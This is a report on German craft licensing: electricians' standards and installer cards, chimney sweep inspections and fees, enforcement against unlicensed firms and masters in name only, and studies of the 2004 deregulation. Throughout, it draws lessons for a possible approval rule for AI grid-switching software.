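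The grid operator may inspect the installation before and after it goes live, and must refuse or cut off the connection if it finds a danger to life. But it has no duty to inspect, and it takes on no liability by not inspecting. The firm itself therefore usually carries out the first check on its work. The property owner is responsible to the grid operator for the installation, even after letting the house to someone else, despite being the least able to judge it.

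These tests would be of little use if electricians set their own limits. The ordinance on grid connections requires work to follow the generally recognised rules of technology, and energy law presumes that a firm has done so if it followed the standards of the VDE, the German association of electrical engineers. The VDE is a private body and its standards are not statutes, so firms may depart from them. Most have little reason to, and a firm that does must show that its own solution meets the recognised rules.

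The standards also give people a way to check disputed work. If the charger catches fire, a court expert can compare the test report with the limits that applied on that day. Someone who signs off an AI system has no comparable limits to measure it against. A registered electrical firm needs access to the current edition of the standards. VDE Verlag charges 490 euros a year for its selection for the electrical trade, or 399 for guild members.

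### Electricians in factories

A car factory's maintenance crew can rewire a production hall without a master, because the Crafts Code exempts auxiliary operations, which are departments that do craft work for the main business. These departments may also serve outsiders in a few cases, such as repairing machines that the factory made.

The factory instead appoints a responsible electrical specialist under the standard DIN VDE 1000-10. According to the Landes-Installateurausschuss Baden-Württemberg, that person can be an engineer, a state-certified technician, an industrial foreman or a master craftsman. The factory doesn't need an entry in the crafts register. If its crew works on installations under the low-voltage ordinance, it can get an entry in the installer register that covers only its own limited range of tasks.

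The physical danger is the same whoever does the wiring, but if the factory hired an outside firm for the same hall, that firm would need a master or one of the recognised equivalents. The difference is that an outside firm sells to strangers who can't judge its competence, while the factory works mainly for itself and already owes its employees a safe workplace.

That reasoning is less convincing when a failure can harm people outside the company. A grid company that built its own switching software would resemble the factory, since it would be both maker and user, but a failure could cut off power to a town. A rule for AI that copied the exemption for in-house work would leave out some of the people it is supposed to protect.

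### Staying up to date

The master's certificate never expires. Someone who passed in 1990, when hardly any German house had a battery or a solar roof, can open an electrical firm today without another examination. A master electrical installer with a certificate that old can also join the installer register without a test on the standards for solar installations and car chargers, which an engineer applying in 2026 has to know (see the table above).

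The main pressure to keep learning comes from the installer card, which proves registration. Under the federal principles, the card should last no longer than five years and should not renew automatically. During that time, each responsible specialist should attend at least two different courses on new or changed rules. The duty to learn can arise before the card expires, since it applies no later than when a relevant standard changes.

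The two-course rule is recent, and the states are phasing it in. In Lower Saxony and Bremen, renewing a card that expires in 2026 requires one course certificate, and renewing a card that expires later requires two (Landesinnungsverband für Elektro- und Informationstechnik Niedersachsen/Bremen, *Fortbildungsnachweise für Verlängerung von Installateurausweisen*, 2025). In Stuttgart, the training centre etz offers a suitable seminar on four dates in 2026 and changes its content every year (etz Stuttgart, *Neuerungen zu DIN VDE*).

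The joint committee recommends topics for the training courses. For 2026, Bundes-Installateurausschuss' *Empfehlungen von aktuellen Schulungsinhalten für Fortbildungsmaßnahmen* (2026) lists new editions of the rules for connecting customers' installations and small generators. It also covers batteries, charging stations and the control equipment that lets a grid operator limit the power large appliances draw when the network is overloaded. Someone who qualified as a master in 1990 therefore has a good chance of hearing about the changes that matter for a home battery.

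The system checks only that the specialist has heard about the new rules. The principles set no minimum number of hours, the model certificate records only attendance, and the grid operator reviews the renewal papers for completeness. The requirement does not cover the journeyman who mounts the battery, so he learns the new rules only if the specialist passes them on.

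## How chimney sweeps inspect buildings for the state

Once the wiring in a house is live, nobody from outside the electrical firm has to check it again, but the district chimney sweep returns at set intervals to inspect the heating and has official powers to do so. The Chimney Sweep Trade Act (Schornsteinfeger-Handwerksgesetz) of 2008 grants these powers, and a separate ordinance on sweeping and inspection sets most of the intervals.

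### The end of the district monopoly

Before the 2008 Act, each district had one master, and property owners had to use that master for all chimney work, from sweeping to inspection. Other masters could start their own businesses only when a district became vacant. The European Commission had objected since 1996 because sweeps from other member states could not enter this market. The opening speaker at a 2008 Bundestag hearing said that EU law made the reform necessary and that Germany risked infringement proceedings without it.

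Parliament opened sweeping and routine measuring to any qualified firm, with full competition from January 2013. Foreign sweeps can take part once they register with a German chamber of crafts and prove their competence, according to Landkreis Freyung-Grafenau's *Informationen zum Schornsteinfeger*, a county guide for owners. Parliament reserved the other tasks for the district chimney sweep, who approves new installations, carries out the periodic inspection, issues the written notice, keeps the district's records and checks any suspected danger.

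When district sweeps had a monopoly, they knew a flue was clean because they had swept it themselves. Now that firms compete for the work, the district sweep needs a report from whichever firm did it. The reform bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung des Schornsteinfegerwesens*, put the expected cost of its reporting duties at 21.75 million euros.

### Appointment for seven years

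The authority advertises each district publicly and appoints a self-employed master, or someone with an equivalent qualification, for seven years. It can ask applicants for a police certificate, and if it asks whether another authority ended an earlier appointment of theirs, it must be told. A sweep whose term runs out may apply again.

Districts are getting harder to fill. Only about 1 percent were vacant in 2024, but large age groups are about to retire, according to the Deutscher Bundestag papers. Parliament responded with two changes in the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Schornsteinfeger-Handwerksgesetzes und der Handwerksordnung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). A district sweep who reaches the age limit of 67 can now apply to finish the current term, up to the age of 70. A master employed by the same firm can also carry out the periodic inspections, which the district sweep previously had to do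 in person.

The district sweep still issues the notice and has to supervise the deputy. If the deputy makes a mistake, the authority disciplines the district sweep, because the drafters didn't want district sweeps to escape discipline by blaming an employee. If disciplining the sweep doesn't help, the authority can also end the deputy's appointment.

### Approval, inspection and notice

State building law requires a certificate that a new stove or boiler installation is suitable and safe before anyone lights it. The district sweep normally issues the certificate, although a state may allow other experts to issue it. The sweep must then send the owner a notice (Feuerstättenbescheid) without delay. In Schleswig-Holstein, the approval of a new building is so similar to a periodic inspection that it counts as one, according to Land Schleswig-Holstein's *Abnahme nach Baurecht* (2018). The first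 periodic inspection there takes place at least three years later.

After that, the sweep returns twice in every seven years, but never before the third year after the last visit. The owner gets at least five working days' notice and, since 2025, the name of the person who may come. The inspection is mainly visual. Dortmund's city administration describes it as an assessment of all the chimneys, stoves and connecting pipes in the house, including single stoves that nobody otherwise checks regularly. The sweep also checks whether the plan showing which appliance uses which chimney is still correct.

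The notice then lists the work the owner must commission and the period for each job. The sweep takes the frequencies from the ordinance, the *Verordnung über die Kehrung und Überprüfung von Anlagen* (2009).

| Installation | Required work |
|---|---|
| Wood or coal stove in regular use all year | Four sweepings a year |
| Wood or coal stove in regular use during the heating season | Three sweepings a year |
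| Wood or coal stove in use more than occasionally, but not regularly | Two sweepings a year |
| Wood or coal stove in occasional use | One sweeping a year |
| Wood or coal stove that works but stands permanently unused | One check a year |
| Gas appliance that does not take its air from the room | One check every second year |
| The same gas appliance with a burner control that recalibrates itself | One check every third year |

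The last two rows follow the same logic as the power limit on balcony solar panels, since a technical safeguard in the product reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the need for a visit.

During a gas check, the sweep normally measures the carbon monoxide in the flue gas. A high reading means the fuel isn't burning completely. If the reading exceeds 1,000 parts per million, a sweep has to repeat the check within six weeks.

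Building work can also trigger a check. New, tightly sealed windows, for instance, may cut off the air that a stove needs, so the ordinance requires whoever ordered the work to have the district sweep examine the air supply and flue as soon as the work is finished. Owners must also report changes to the heating installation itself, according to the Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Wirtschaft, Verkehr und Bauen.

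### When the owner does nothing

The owner chooses a firm and gives it a copy of the notice. The firm does the work and records the date and any defects on a form. Under the 2025 amendments, the owner must send this form to the district sweep within 14 days of the work, and it must arrive no later than 14 days after the deadline in the notice. Previously only the second limit applied, and sweeps were receiving bundles of forms at the last moment. An owner who sends the form late now risks a fine. The firm often sends the form for the owner.

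If no proof arrives, the district sweep informs the county or city authority, which issues a second notice with a new deadline and charges the owner for it. If the owner still does nothing, the authority sends a sweep to do the work and bills the owner, a step called compulsory execution. It should normally send the district sweep, but since 2025 it can pick one from another district, because the drafters hoped that a different sweep might calm the dispute.

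Owners can challenge a notice in court. The Federal Administrative Court (2015) heard a challenge to a notice that a Bavarian sweep had issued in October 2012. The parties had settled part of the case, and the owner lost the rest. A Bavarian court decided in *Erfolglose Klage gegen einen Zweitbescheid des Landratsamtes* (2024) that a notice also binds someone who buys the property without knowing about the notice.

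This procedure can be slow. One Bavarian owner received a notice in May 2023 and a second in October 2024, but the authority didn't threaten to use force until November 2024, eighteen months after the first notice. The court refused to stop the authority and valued the dispute at 281.25 euros.

If a sweep finds during an inspection that an installation poses an immediate danger, the Act says the sweep must take provisional safety measures on the spot, which can include shutting it down. The district sweep then reports this to the authority. An employed deputy has the same duty.

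### A house with a gas boiler and a wood stove

Suppose a couple buys an older house in Kiel in June 2026. The house has a condensing gas boiler that draws its air from outside through its own pipe. The notice issued to the previous owner requires a boiler check every second year, next in 2027, and now binds the couple.

In September the couple have a wood stove installed for winter weekends. The district sweep inspects the stove, its connecting pipe and the old brick chimney, certifies that they are safe to use, and issues a supplementary notice. Because the couple will use the stove more than occasionally but not regularly, the notice requires two sweepings a year, one by the end of April and one by the end of October. The sweep schedules the boiler check for the same period as the spring sweeping, so one visit covers both.

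The couple hires a cheaper firm from a neighbouring town, which comes on 12 April 2027. The chimney is fine, but the boiler's flue gas contains 1,400 parts per million of carbon monoxide. A heating engineer cleans the burner, and the sweep has until 24 May to measure again. The form for the April visit must be sent by 26 April and reach the district sweep by 14 May.

In autumn the couple forgets about the stove. By 14 November the district sweep has received no proof that it was swept and tells the city, which sends a second notice. The couple ignores that too, so the city commissions the district sweep to do the work. The couple pays for the second notice, the compulsory execution and the sweeping.

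In spring 2028 they replace the draughty windows. This doesn't affect the boiler, but the stove takes its air from the living room, so they have to call the district sweep. Fees for official work are fixed in units, and Bundesgesetzblatt's *Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Kehr- und Überprüfungsordnung* (2025) raised the unit from 1.20 to 1.40 euros before tax. At 0.8 units a minute, a 40-minute visit costs 44.80 euros. The ordinance caps the charge for an on-site visit at 63 euros.

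The periodic inspection is due that autumn, four years after the last one. In the attic, the sweep finds a crack in the brick chimney with soot around it. She forbids the couple to use the stove and reports this to the city. The boiler can stay on because it has a separate flue. Once a builder has relined the chimney, the sweep confirms that the stove is safe and records when the defect was fixed.

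### An inspector who also sells the work

The district sweep in Kiel told the couple that they needed two sweepings a year, a service her own firm sells. If they had hired her, she would have decided what work they needed, done it and checked it.

Under the old monopoly this conflict was at least as serious, because the owner couldn't hire another sweep. The reform let owners choose their sweep, but the district sweep now reads her competitors' forms and inspects chimneys they have swept, and she may gain a customer by finding fault.

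The main safeguard against unnecessary work is the ordinance's table of sweeping frequencies. A sweep can't order a third sweeping to make up for slow business, because only the authority can raise the number, and only for safety reasons. The owner also has to give the notice to whichever firm does the work. If it lists three sweepings where the ordinance requires two, a rival firm has good reason to point that out.

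The table is less helpful when the sweep has to judge how people use a stove. A stove used "more than occasionally" needs one more sweeping a year than a stove used "occasionally." In a case published by Justiz Sachsen, an owner who used a coal boiler for both heating and hot water challenged his sweep's 2018 notice up to Saxony's higher administrative court. The court found his grounds for an appeal insufficient.

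The sweep also decides whether a clean-burning stove needs only one sweeping a year instead of two. If she agrees to one, her firm may lose a job every year. Since 2025 she can charge 35 euros for refusing such a request, but she also earns a fee for granting it because she has to change the notice.

Some of the other fees reward bad findings. The sweep may charge for investigating a suspected danger only if there is a defect. This protects people from paying for a neighbour's false alarm, but the sweep goes unpaid if she finds none. For one of the energy-saving checks sweeps now do, the fee is 7 euros if all is well and 42 euros if the owner has made the building worse. Documenting a violation no doubt takes longer, but a flat fee would be a safer way to pay an inspector.

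A sweep's neutrality is also hard to supervise when the authority mostly sees forms and the sweep is the only official who sees the chimney. The trade as a whole also has an interest in what must be checked. In its *Vorschlag zur Änderung der Kehr- und Überprüfungsordnung* (2026), the sweeps' national association asked the economics ministry to change the list of installations that need checking, including by adding stores for wood pellets. There may be good reasons for this addition, since stored pellets can give off carbon monoxide, but sweeps would do the extra checks themselves.

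### What a rule for AI could borrow

The district sweep keeps a register (Kehrbuch) of every installation in the district, listing its type, fuel, output, age, inspection dates and any defects found. Since 2025 the register must be electronic, the sweep must review the entries at least every quarter, and a correction may not hide the original entry. Such records can also show national patterns. Bundesverband des Schornsteinfegerhandwerks (2026) reported that about 66 percent of gas heaters without condensing technology were more than 20 years old in 2025, as were over 86 percent of the oil heaters.

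A similar register for the switching software would show which of the forty grid companies runs which version and within what limits. If one company discovered a dangerous fault, the authority could warn the other thirty-nine the same day. But someone would have to look after the data. Some departing sweeps took their duty to delete old records without delay so literally that the data for whole districts was lost. They must now keep the records until either their successor, who has six weeks to check, or the supervisory authority has confirmed a proper handover. A register kept only on the vendor's computers could also be lost if the vendor went bankrupt.

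The second feature is inspection after approval. The stove in Kiel was safe in September 2026, and the sweep was right to approve it. The missed sweeping, the new windows and the crack all came later. A signer who approves switching software once and never returns would miss later problems like these. The German rules require another inspection on a scheduled date and after a change to the building. For software that a vendor can replace overnight, inspection after a change matters more than scheduled inspection.

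The third is the power to shut an installation down without asking its owner or maker. An engineer on the vendor's payroll would have no such power over a customer's control room, so a public authority would have to grant it. Using it would be harder than in Kiel, where the couple could keep warm with the boiler. If the control room staff no longer know how to plan switching operations themselves, an inspector may hesitate to turn off even a clearly faulty system. The grid company would therefore have to keep its staff practised in the manual procedures, and the inspector would have to check that it does.

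## Enforcement against unlicensed firms and masters in name only

No official regularly visits electrical firms the way chimney sweeps return to the same houses every few years. The authorities learn of most breaches from paperwork or a tip-off. Paperwork can expose a firm with no entry in the crafts register, but it reveals little about a firm whose registered master never turns up.

### How the authorities find unregistered firms

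Anyone who starts a business in Germany has to notify the local trade office, which informs the chamber of commerce, the chamber of crafts or both. Failure to notify the office can lead to a fine of up to 1,000 euros, according to IHK's *Werbung ohne Handwerksrolleneintragung?* (2019), a chamber of commerce leaflet. If an unregistered fitter in Stuttgart tells the trade office that he will install car chargers, the chamber of crafts need only check its own register to see that he isn't listed.

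This comparison misses a fitter who notifies nobody. A competitor or customer then has to report him, and the responsible authority may have little time to pursue the report. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the districts and larger cities handle these cases. *Schwarzarbeit im Handwerk effektiv und nachhaltig bekämpfen* (2022), a resolution of the Dortmund chamber of crafts (Handwerkskammer Dortmund), called on them to provide more staff and better training.

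Since March 2017 the local authorities have been able to enter business premises, inspect documents and check identities themselves. Later that year the Baden-Württembergischer Handwerkstag, the state's crafts association, complained in its *Positionspapier zur Bekämpfung von Schwarzarbeit* (2017) that many of them still left enforcement against undeclared work to a single employee with numerous other duties. The paper also explains why the chambers in that state had stopped using their own investigators. Investigators could enter the suspect's premises but not the customer's, where electricians do most of their work, and the authorities couldn't use the investigators' findings to prosecute anyone.

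Customs has far more staff for this work, but it looks for different offences, mainly unpaid taxes, unpaid social contributions and wages below the legal minimum. *Es geht um Fairness und Transparenz* (Farnschläder, 2024) reports that in 2023 customs checked 999 employers in the electrical trade and opened 500 criminal and 669 administrative proceedings. Some of those proceedings began with tip-offs, so the figures don't mean that half the firms it checked had committed a crime. They also don't show how many firms lacked a master.

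The federal government told the Bundestag in 2024 that customs can, in principle, inspect any firm with at least one employee. Customs is therefore unlikely to inspect an unregistered electrician who works alone. In *Effektivere Bekämpfung der Schwarzarbeit* (2024), the crafts confederation ZDH asked the government to give municipal authorities stronger powers and not to neglect small firms when concentrating checks on high-risk businesses.

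### Fines and closure

Germany's *Schwarzarbeitsbekämpfungsgesetz (SchwarzArbG)* counts running a licensed trade without an entry in the crafts register as undeclared work, so an electrician who pays all his taxes can still be guilty of it.

The maximum fine in 2017 was 50,000 euros for work on a considerable scale, and 10,000 euros for the lesser offence of practising a craft unlawfully. The authority can exceed either limit to take away the offender's profit. A firm that made 80,000 euros from unlicensed wiring could in theory lose all of it.

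There appears to be no national count of these cases. Baden-Württemberg's crafts association compiles its own from figures that the local authorities send it.

| Baden-Württemberg | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a fine | 200 | 364 |
| Total fines | about 1.8 million euros | 551,926 euros |
| Average fine | 9,130 euros | 1,516 euros |

Cases may have increased because more people broke the law or because some authorities became more active. The average fine in 2016 was about 3 percent of the higher maximum, and less than the fees for a master's course. Many authorities issued no fines at all, some of them for years.

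The Baden-Württembergischer Handwerkstag suspects that the authorities set fines low so that offenders will pay without contesting them. The local authority that investigated keeps the money if the offender pays at once, but the fine goes to the state treasury if the case goes to court. The association offers no proof that this explains the low fines, but the rule creates a poor incentive. Handwerkskammer Dortmund asked its own state to change the same rule.

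The authorities also have discretion over whether to pursue a case, because the breach is an administrative offence, not a crime. The *Bußgeldkatalog der Hamburgischen Bezirksämter* (2014), the schedule of fines for Hamburg's district offices, lets officials give a warning for a minor offence or drop the proceedings.

An order to stop trading is a more serious threat than a fine of 1,500 euros. If a registered firm no longer meets the conditions, the chamber first announces that it will delete the firm's entry, and the owner can challenge the announcement in court. If the owner keeps trading after the deletion, the authority can prohibit the business.

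An unlicensed craftsman also can't qualify for a permit by working illegally until he has enough experience. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Kein Anspruch auf Ausübungsberechtigung nach unzulässiger selbständiger Handwerksausübung* (2015) reports that the Federal Administrative Court ruled this out in a 2015 case about a painter with a one-man business. Otherwise the permit for experienced journeymen would have rewarded people for ignoring the master requirement.

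### Lawsuits by rivals and customers

Competitors often notice an unlicensed firm before any official does, and they have a financial reason to act. Many of their complaints go to the Wettbewerbszentrale, a business association that enforces the law against unfair competition. Its 1,800 members include chambers and guilds. It handles an average of 684 cases from the crafts each year, including cases about misleading advertising. Over five years it stopped more than 2,300 infringements, and only about 80 disputes went to court.

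Its lawyer Marvin Dinges told Farnschläder that the association can sometimes end a breach within weeks if it has the evidence. He sees more and more crews installing heat pumps and solar panels without the right to do so. Some act in bad faith, but he finds that others start work and learn about the register afterwards.

Lawsuits by rivals cost the taxpayer nothing and don't depend on overworked municipal staff. But competitors sue when they lose orders, and a cheap, careful unlicensed electrician may take more orders from them than a dangerous one. These lawsuits can therefore enforce the registration requirement but still miss the firms most likely to hurt someone.

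If a customer didn't know that a firm was unregistered, German courts have generally treated the contract as valid, so the customer can still demand that the firm repair bad work. Customers who agreed to pay cash without an invoice so that both sides could avoid tax have less protection. In Bundesgerichtshof (2008), the Federal Court of Justice held that a builder who had done bad work could not normally use the illegality of such a deal as a defence. The court abandoned this view in 2013, and these customers lost their claims for defects. The change discourages customers from making such deals, but it also protects builders who do bad work.

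Insurance may not cover unlicensed work, because a firm's liability policy normally covers only the activities it has declared to the insurer. A company insured for laying floors may have no cover if its wiring starts a fire. Even a valid warranty becomes worthless if the firm closes. ifh Göttingen's *Stellungnahme zur Wiedereinführung der Meisterpflicht im Handwerk* (2019), a statement to parliament from the crafts research institute at the University of Göttingen, noted this problem in the building trades.

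### Registering in an easier trade

ifh Göttingen also warned about firms that register properly but in the wrong trade. Some trades overlap so much that a founder can choose the one with fewer requirements. In 2019 a painter needed a master's certificate but an interior decorator did not, although both could do some of the same work. Tilers, parquet layers and floor layers overlapped similarly. The institute concluded that restoring the master requirement for one trade could have no effect unless parliament also included neighbouring trades.

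Parliament took only part of this advice. In 2020 it restored the master requirement for twelve trades, including interior decorators, tilers and parquet layers, but not for floor layers. A founder who wants to avoid the examination can still register as a floor layer and then accept a parquet job. The chamber's records would show nothing wrong, so someone would have to inspect the floor to find the violation.

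Dinges describes the same trick with barbershops, where the owner uses the name as cover to offer ordinary haircuts without the qualification for them. Dinges has also come across firms all over Germany that present themselves as upholstery workshops on websites with the same design, but are run by someone with no right to practise the trade.

The Crafts Code, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, lets firms do some work in trades they aren't licensed for. A firm licensed in one trade may do work from another if it is technically connected with its own services or complements them commercially. A kitchen shop can have its staff do joinery for customers without a master, as long as the hours in a year don't exceed those of one joiner working full-time alone. A firm may also combine several minor tasks that need no licence, unless together they amount to the core of a licensed trade.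 These rules are sensible for firms that do varied work, but an inspector needs to know a firm's actual jobs and hours to apply them.

Electrical work is harder to disguise, because a floor layer who got past the chamber's checks would still need to be listed in the grid operator's installer register.

### Masters in name only

An investor who wants to open an electrical firm can avoid all these problems by paying a master for the use of his name. The two sign a contract for a full-time post, and the chamber registers the firm, but the master stays at home or keeps his other job. The chambers call this master a Konzessionsträger, roughly a licence carrier.

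Amlang's *Meistertitel nur zum Schein?* describes a plastering company whose managing director was not a master. He hired a master plasterer under a contract meant only to be shown to the chamber. The master presented himself to the chamber as technical manager but never did the job, and the company paid him much less than the contract stated. When the payments stopped, he sued for his wages.

The Federal Labour Court dismissed the claim in March 2009. It held that the contract was void because the parties had used it to get around the Crafts Code. The ruling gives masters a reason not to lend out their titles, since they cannot enforce the fee, but it does not deter companies, which can use a master's name and then refuse to pay.

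A firm can also end up with a master in name only without planning to. If its manager resigns and nobody tells the chamber, the firm's entry in the register doesn't change. In Berlin, either the owner or the employed manager can report the departure, according to Service-Portal Berlin. The owner has a reason to delay the report, because the firm then needs a replacement.

Chambers look for warning signs other than low pay and a second job. Handwerkskammer Dortmund's *Anerkennung von Betriebsleitern* (2024) rules out managers who work freelance and send invoices. The chamber normally expects a full-time employee and allows one person to manage several firms only in rare cases. Handwerkskammer Ulm may ask for proof that the firm has registered the manager for social insurance.

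Distance also matters, because Handwerkskammer des Saarlandes' *Merkblatt zum Betriebsleiter* (2023) requires managers to know the business well through direct and regular contact, which is difficult from the other end of the country. The Crafts Code lets the chambers exchange data on managers, so the Stuttgart chamber can find out that a new applicant already manages a firm in Hamburg.

The most detailed recent case concerns a barbershop in Saxony whose owner had no master's certificate. The state's higher administrative court issued its decision on 30 June 2026, and Justiz Sachsen published it. The registered manager, a master hairdresser, was contracted to work 40 hours a week, from 10:00 to 18:30 each day, for 1,650 euros a month before tax. That came to 9.52 euros an hour, below the minimum wage of 10.45 euros.

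District officers visited the shop 17 times between May and December 2024 and never found her there. When they returned with customs officers in April 2025, she appeared only after someone phoned her at home. None of the employees they questioned knew her by name, and the neighbouring shopkeepers had never noticed a woman working there.

The chamber announced that it would delete the shop from the register and ordered immediate enforcement. The owner replied that the manager lived eight minutes away and that large salon chains also shared one master among several branches. No customer had complained in three years. He argued that even a master standing beside the chair couldn't stop a barber from cutting an ear.

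The court agreed that a master need not watch every cut. But it held that she must spend a significant amount of time in the shop to direct the work, and that being available by telephone is not enough. It therefore found that the chamber had grounds to delete the entry.

The court still let the shop stay open while the main dispute continued, because closing a business at that stage requires evidence of a concrete danger. The authorities knew of no breach of professional duties in the shop and no resulting risk to health. Hairdressing needs a licence because the work can injure people, yet the court found little sign of danger in a salon that had apparently run for years with hardly any involvement from a master.

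In return, the manager must be present for at least 87 hours a month, about half her contractual hours. Documented holidays and sick leave count towards the total. She records her hours in a signed list, which the owner sends to the chamber within the first two weeks of the next month. If the list is late or the hours fall short, the chamber can end the reprieve by letter. This is a practical compromise, but the chamber is once again relying on a document the manager signed. If it doubts the list, it will have to ask someone to visit the shop again.

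Judges are stricter in the health trades. The defendants in a case before the Oberlandesgericht München, a civil appeal court, used one master for two hearing-aid shops fairly close together. They argued that the arrangement had to be lawful because the chamber had examined and registered it. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice required a master to be constantly present in each shop in these trades, with very narrow exceptions. The court in Saxony left open whether hairdressers must meet the same standard. It also cited a 2015 ruling from Berlin-Brandenburg against masters who visit only occasionally because they manage many firms or firms far apart.

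A nominal master electrician would be harder to catch than the hairdresser, because the officers in Saxony knew where she should have been and when. An electrician who isn't in the office may be on any of eight building sites, so absence from the office doesn't show that the master is nominal. An inspector would have to ask the fitters who assigns their work and who reads their test reports, and an owner could tell them in advance what to answer.

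A clerk can check a registration in a few minutes, but the officers in Saxony visited one small shop 17 times over seven months, and it was still open a year and a half after the last visit. An AI rule that only checked for signatures would have the same weakness. The vendor of the switching software could pay a qualified engineer a small fee to sign, and the approval would look the same as one based on months of testing. An authority could look for the signs that chambers use, such as a low fee or one engineer signing for dozens of systems. It would also need to ask the engineer about the tests and why they approved the system, since even a full-time signer may have left the work to others or given in to an employer's pressure.

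## Evidence on quality, safety and cost

The 2004 reform allows a far larger comparison than the single case of the barbershop in Saxony. On 1 January 2004, it released 53 trades from the master requirement and left 41 under it. Anyone could now enter the released trades, while the rest stayed closed to most people. Economists call this a natural experiment because the reform, though not intended as a test, created two groups to compare.

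### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Counting tiling firms before and after 2004 wouldn't be enough. Germany was in recession in 2003, the state was paying unemployed people to start businesses, and ten countries joined the European Union in May 2004. Any of these could have changed the number of tilers without a new Crafts Code. The difference-in-differences method deals with this by subtracting the change in the trades that stayed licensed:

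effect = (released trades after − released trades before) − (licensed trades after − licensed trades before)

A recession that hits both groups equally does not affect the result. Neither does a permanent difference between them, for instance if roofers earn more than tilers every year.

The sum is easy to do by hand with figures from *Regulatory Effects of the Amendment to the HwO in 2004* (Rostam-Afschar, 2015), a study for the European Commission. The figures show the share of people in each group of trades who are self-employed, and come from the microcensus, Germany's official household survey.

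| Group | Self-employed in 2003 | Self-employed in 2008 | Change in points | Extra gain of the released trades over this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released trades | 7.54% | 9.78% | +2.24 | |
| Licensed trades that experienced journeymen may now enter | 15.80% | 17.24% | +1.44 | 0.80 |
| Licensed trades that still exclude those journeymen | 19.68% | 19.30% | −0.38 | 2.62 |
| All working people | 11.56% | 11.95% | +0.39 | 1.85 |

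The estimated effect ranges from 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. The lowest figure is probably too low, because the reform also loosened the rules for the comparison group behind it by admitting journeymen with six years' experience. The highest comes from a comparison with chimney sweeps and health trades such as opticians, a small and unusual group. Published studies adjust for age, schooling and many other factors, but they still have to choose a comparison group.

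They also have to assume that the released trades and those that stayed licensed would have moved in parallel without the reform, although parliament did not choose the released trades at random. Workers in the released trades were older and less educated on average, earned less, and included more women and more people born abroad. In *Entry Barriers and the Labor Market Outcomes of Incumbent Workers*, Lergetporer, Ruhose and Simon (2018) weighted workers in the licensed trades so that the two groups' average characteristics matched exactly before the reform, then tracked the same people in social security records until 2014. Pay in the two groups had developed very similarly before 2004, which makes the assumption more believable.

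### Three times as many firms

Nobody disputes that the reform led to many new businesses. The number of firms in the released trades doubled by 2006 and had more than tripled by 2014, while the number in the licensed trades hardly changed. The released trades made up only 11 percent of craft businesses in 2003.

Much of the growth came from people the old rule had kept out. *Entry Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rostam-Afschar 2010), an early study with data up to 2006, found that the probability of starting a business almost doubled for less qualified craftsmen. ifh Göttingen, the crafts research institute, found in its 2019 literature review that immigrants and women also benefited.

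Of the firms founded in the released trades in 2001, 69 percent were still in business five years later, compared with 46 percent of those founded in 2007. These percentages come from the registers of selected chambers, and there is no comparison group. Firms founded in 2007 also had to get through the financial crisis, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the reform. Studies that use the microcensus disagree about whether the reform made firms more likely to close. The survey records a person's occupation but not whether the firm belongs to a chamber of crafts, so it includes some people who were never subject to the Crafts Code.

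The effect on employees was small. Lergetporer and colleagues estimate that people already working in the released trades earned on average 2.3 percent less between 2004 and 2014 than they would have without the reform, and 4.3 percent less by 2014. Their unemployment rate rose by an extra 0.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the usual rate in the sample. The losses were largest in firms with fewer than 20 employees. Without weighting, the estimated average loss is 4 percent, so part of the raw difference reflects who worked in these trades.

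When the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, relative pay in those industries fell by as much as 10 to 15 percent. A tripling of firms should have lowered pay by more than 2.3 percent, and Lergetporer and colleagues think it didn't because the newcomers were weak competitors. Most worked alone, and about 60 percent disappeared within five years, slightly more than the chamber registers suggest. The reform did not raise total employment in the released trades. In the studies it reviewed, ifh Göttingen found no measurable effect on the incomes of the self-employed.

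The number of master's examinations in the released trades fell by about 60 percent, though some people still took them because they thought the title worth having. In 2017, 26 percent of owners who had founded their firm after the reform held a master's certificate, compared with 74 percent of those who had started earlier.

The effect on apprentices took longer to appear because the government also suspended the separate examination for people who train apprentices from 2003 to 2009. This made training easier just as the master requirement disappeared. Studies that include the years from 2009 show a decline, while those limited to the first years do not. Rostam-Afschar found the decline slight, but ifh Göttingen took it seriously enough to recommend bringing the requirement back.

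That recommendation is based on the argument that a country with fewer trained people will innovate less, not on evidence that tilers' work got worse. A fall in the number of certificates shows that fewer people took an examination, but not whether the quality of tiling changed.

### What customers noticed

Nobody had established by 2019 whether the reform lowered the quality of craft work. ifh Göttingen's review found no study that could show cause and effect, because Germany doesn't collect data on the quality of work such as tiling or photography over time. Statisticians also publish no price index for individual crafts, so the expected benefit of competition to customers is also unproven.

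The best attempt to get around this uses customer ratings. *Masterful Meisters* (Fredriksen, Runst and Bizer, 2016) uses data from MyHammer, a website where customers post jobs and craft firms compete for them. Only customers who have dealt with a firm through the site can rate it, which makes fake reviews harder. To limit the sample to trades in which the certificate is voluntary, the paper excludes categories of work in which more than 80 percent of firms had a master. That left 5,144 firms and about 35,000 ratings for work such as tiling, flooring and interior decoration.

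Firms with a master did slightly better. They had a 93 percent chance of getting the top overall rating, against 91 percent for firms without one, and an 83 percent chance of getting the top score for quality, against 80 percent. They also stayed on the site longer, by a median of about 256 days, which probably means the site worked better for them.

About 92 percent of customers on MyHammer gave the highest overall rating, which leaves little room for a master to stand out. Bad firms may never join the site, or may leave after a few poor reviews. Fredriksen and colleagues tried several statistical corrections for this, but the result changed little. The sample also differs from what they wanted, since it includes painting and varnishing, although painters still need a master by law. Only 39 percent of the firms in that category had one.

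A more basic problem is that the certificate may not have caused the better ratings. A careful tiler is more likely to take a voluntary examination and also more likely to lay a good floor, so the ratings could look the same even if the course taught nothing. This matters little to customers, who can still use the title to find a good firm, but it matters a great deal to legislators, because forcing careless tilers through the course might not make them careful. Fredriksen and colleagues read their result as an argument against making the title compulsory, because if customers can recognise good firms by a voluntary title, the state has less reason to ban firms without one.

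In the same study, sole traders, who are personally liable for their firm's debts, got better ratings than firms with limited liability. Personal liability may therefore explain some of the quality that people attribute to the master certificate.

In a 2010 survey cited by ifh Göttingen, expert assessors reported that tilers without proven qualifications caused more cases of damage, which contrasts with the mild MyHammer result. The tilers' trade association paid for the survey, and assessors mostly see jobs that have already gone wrong.

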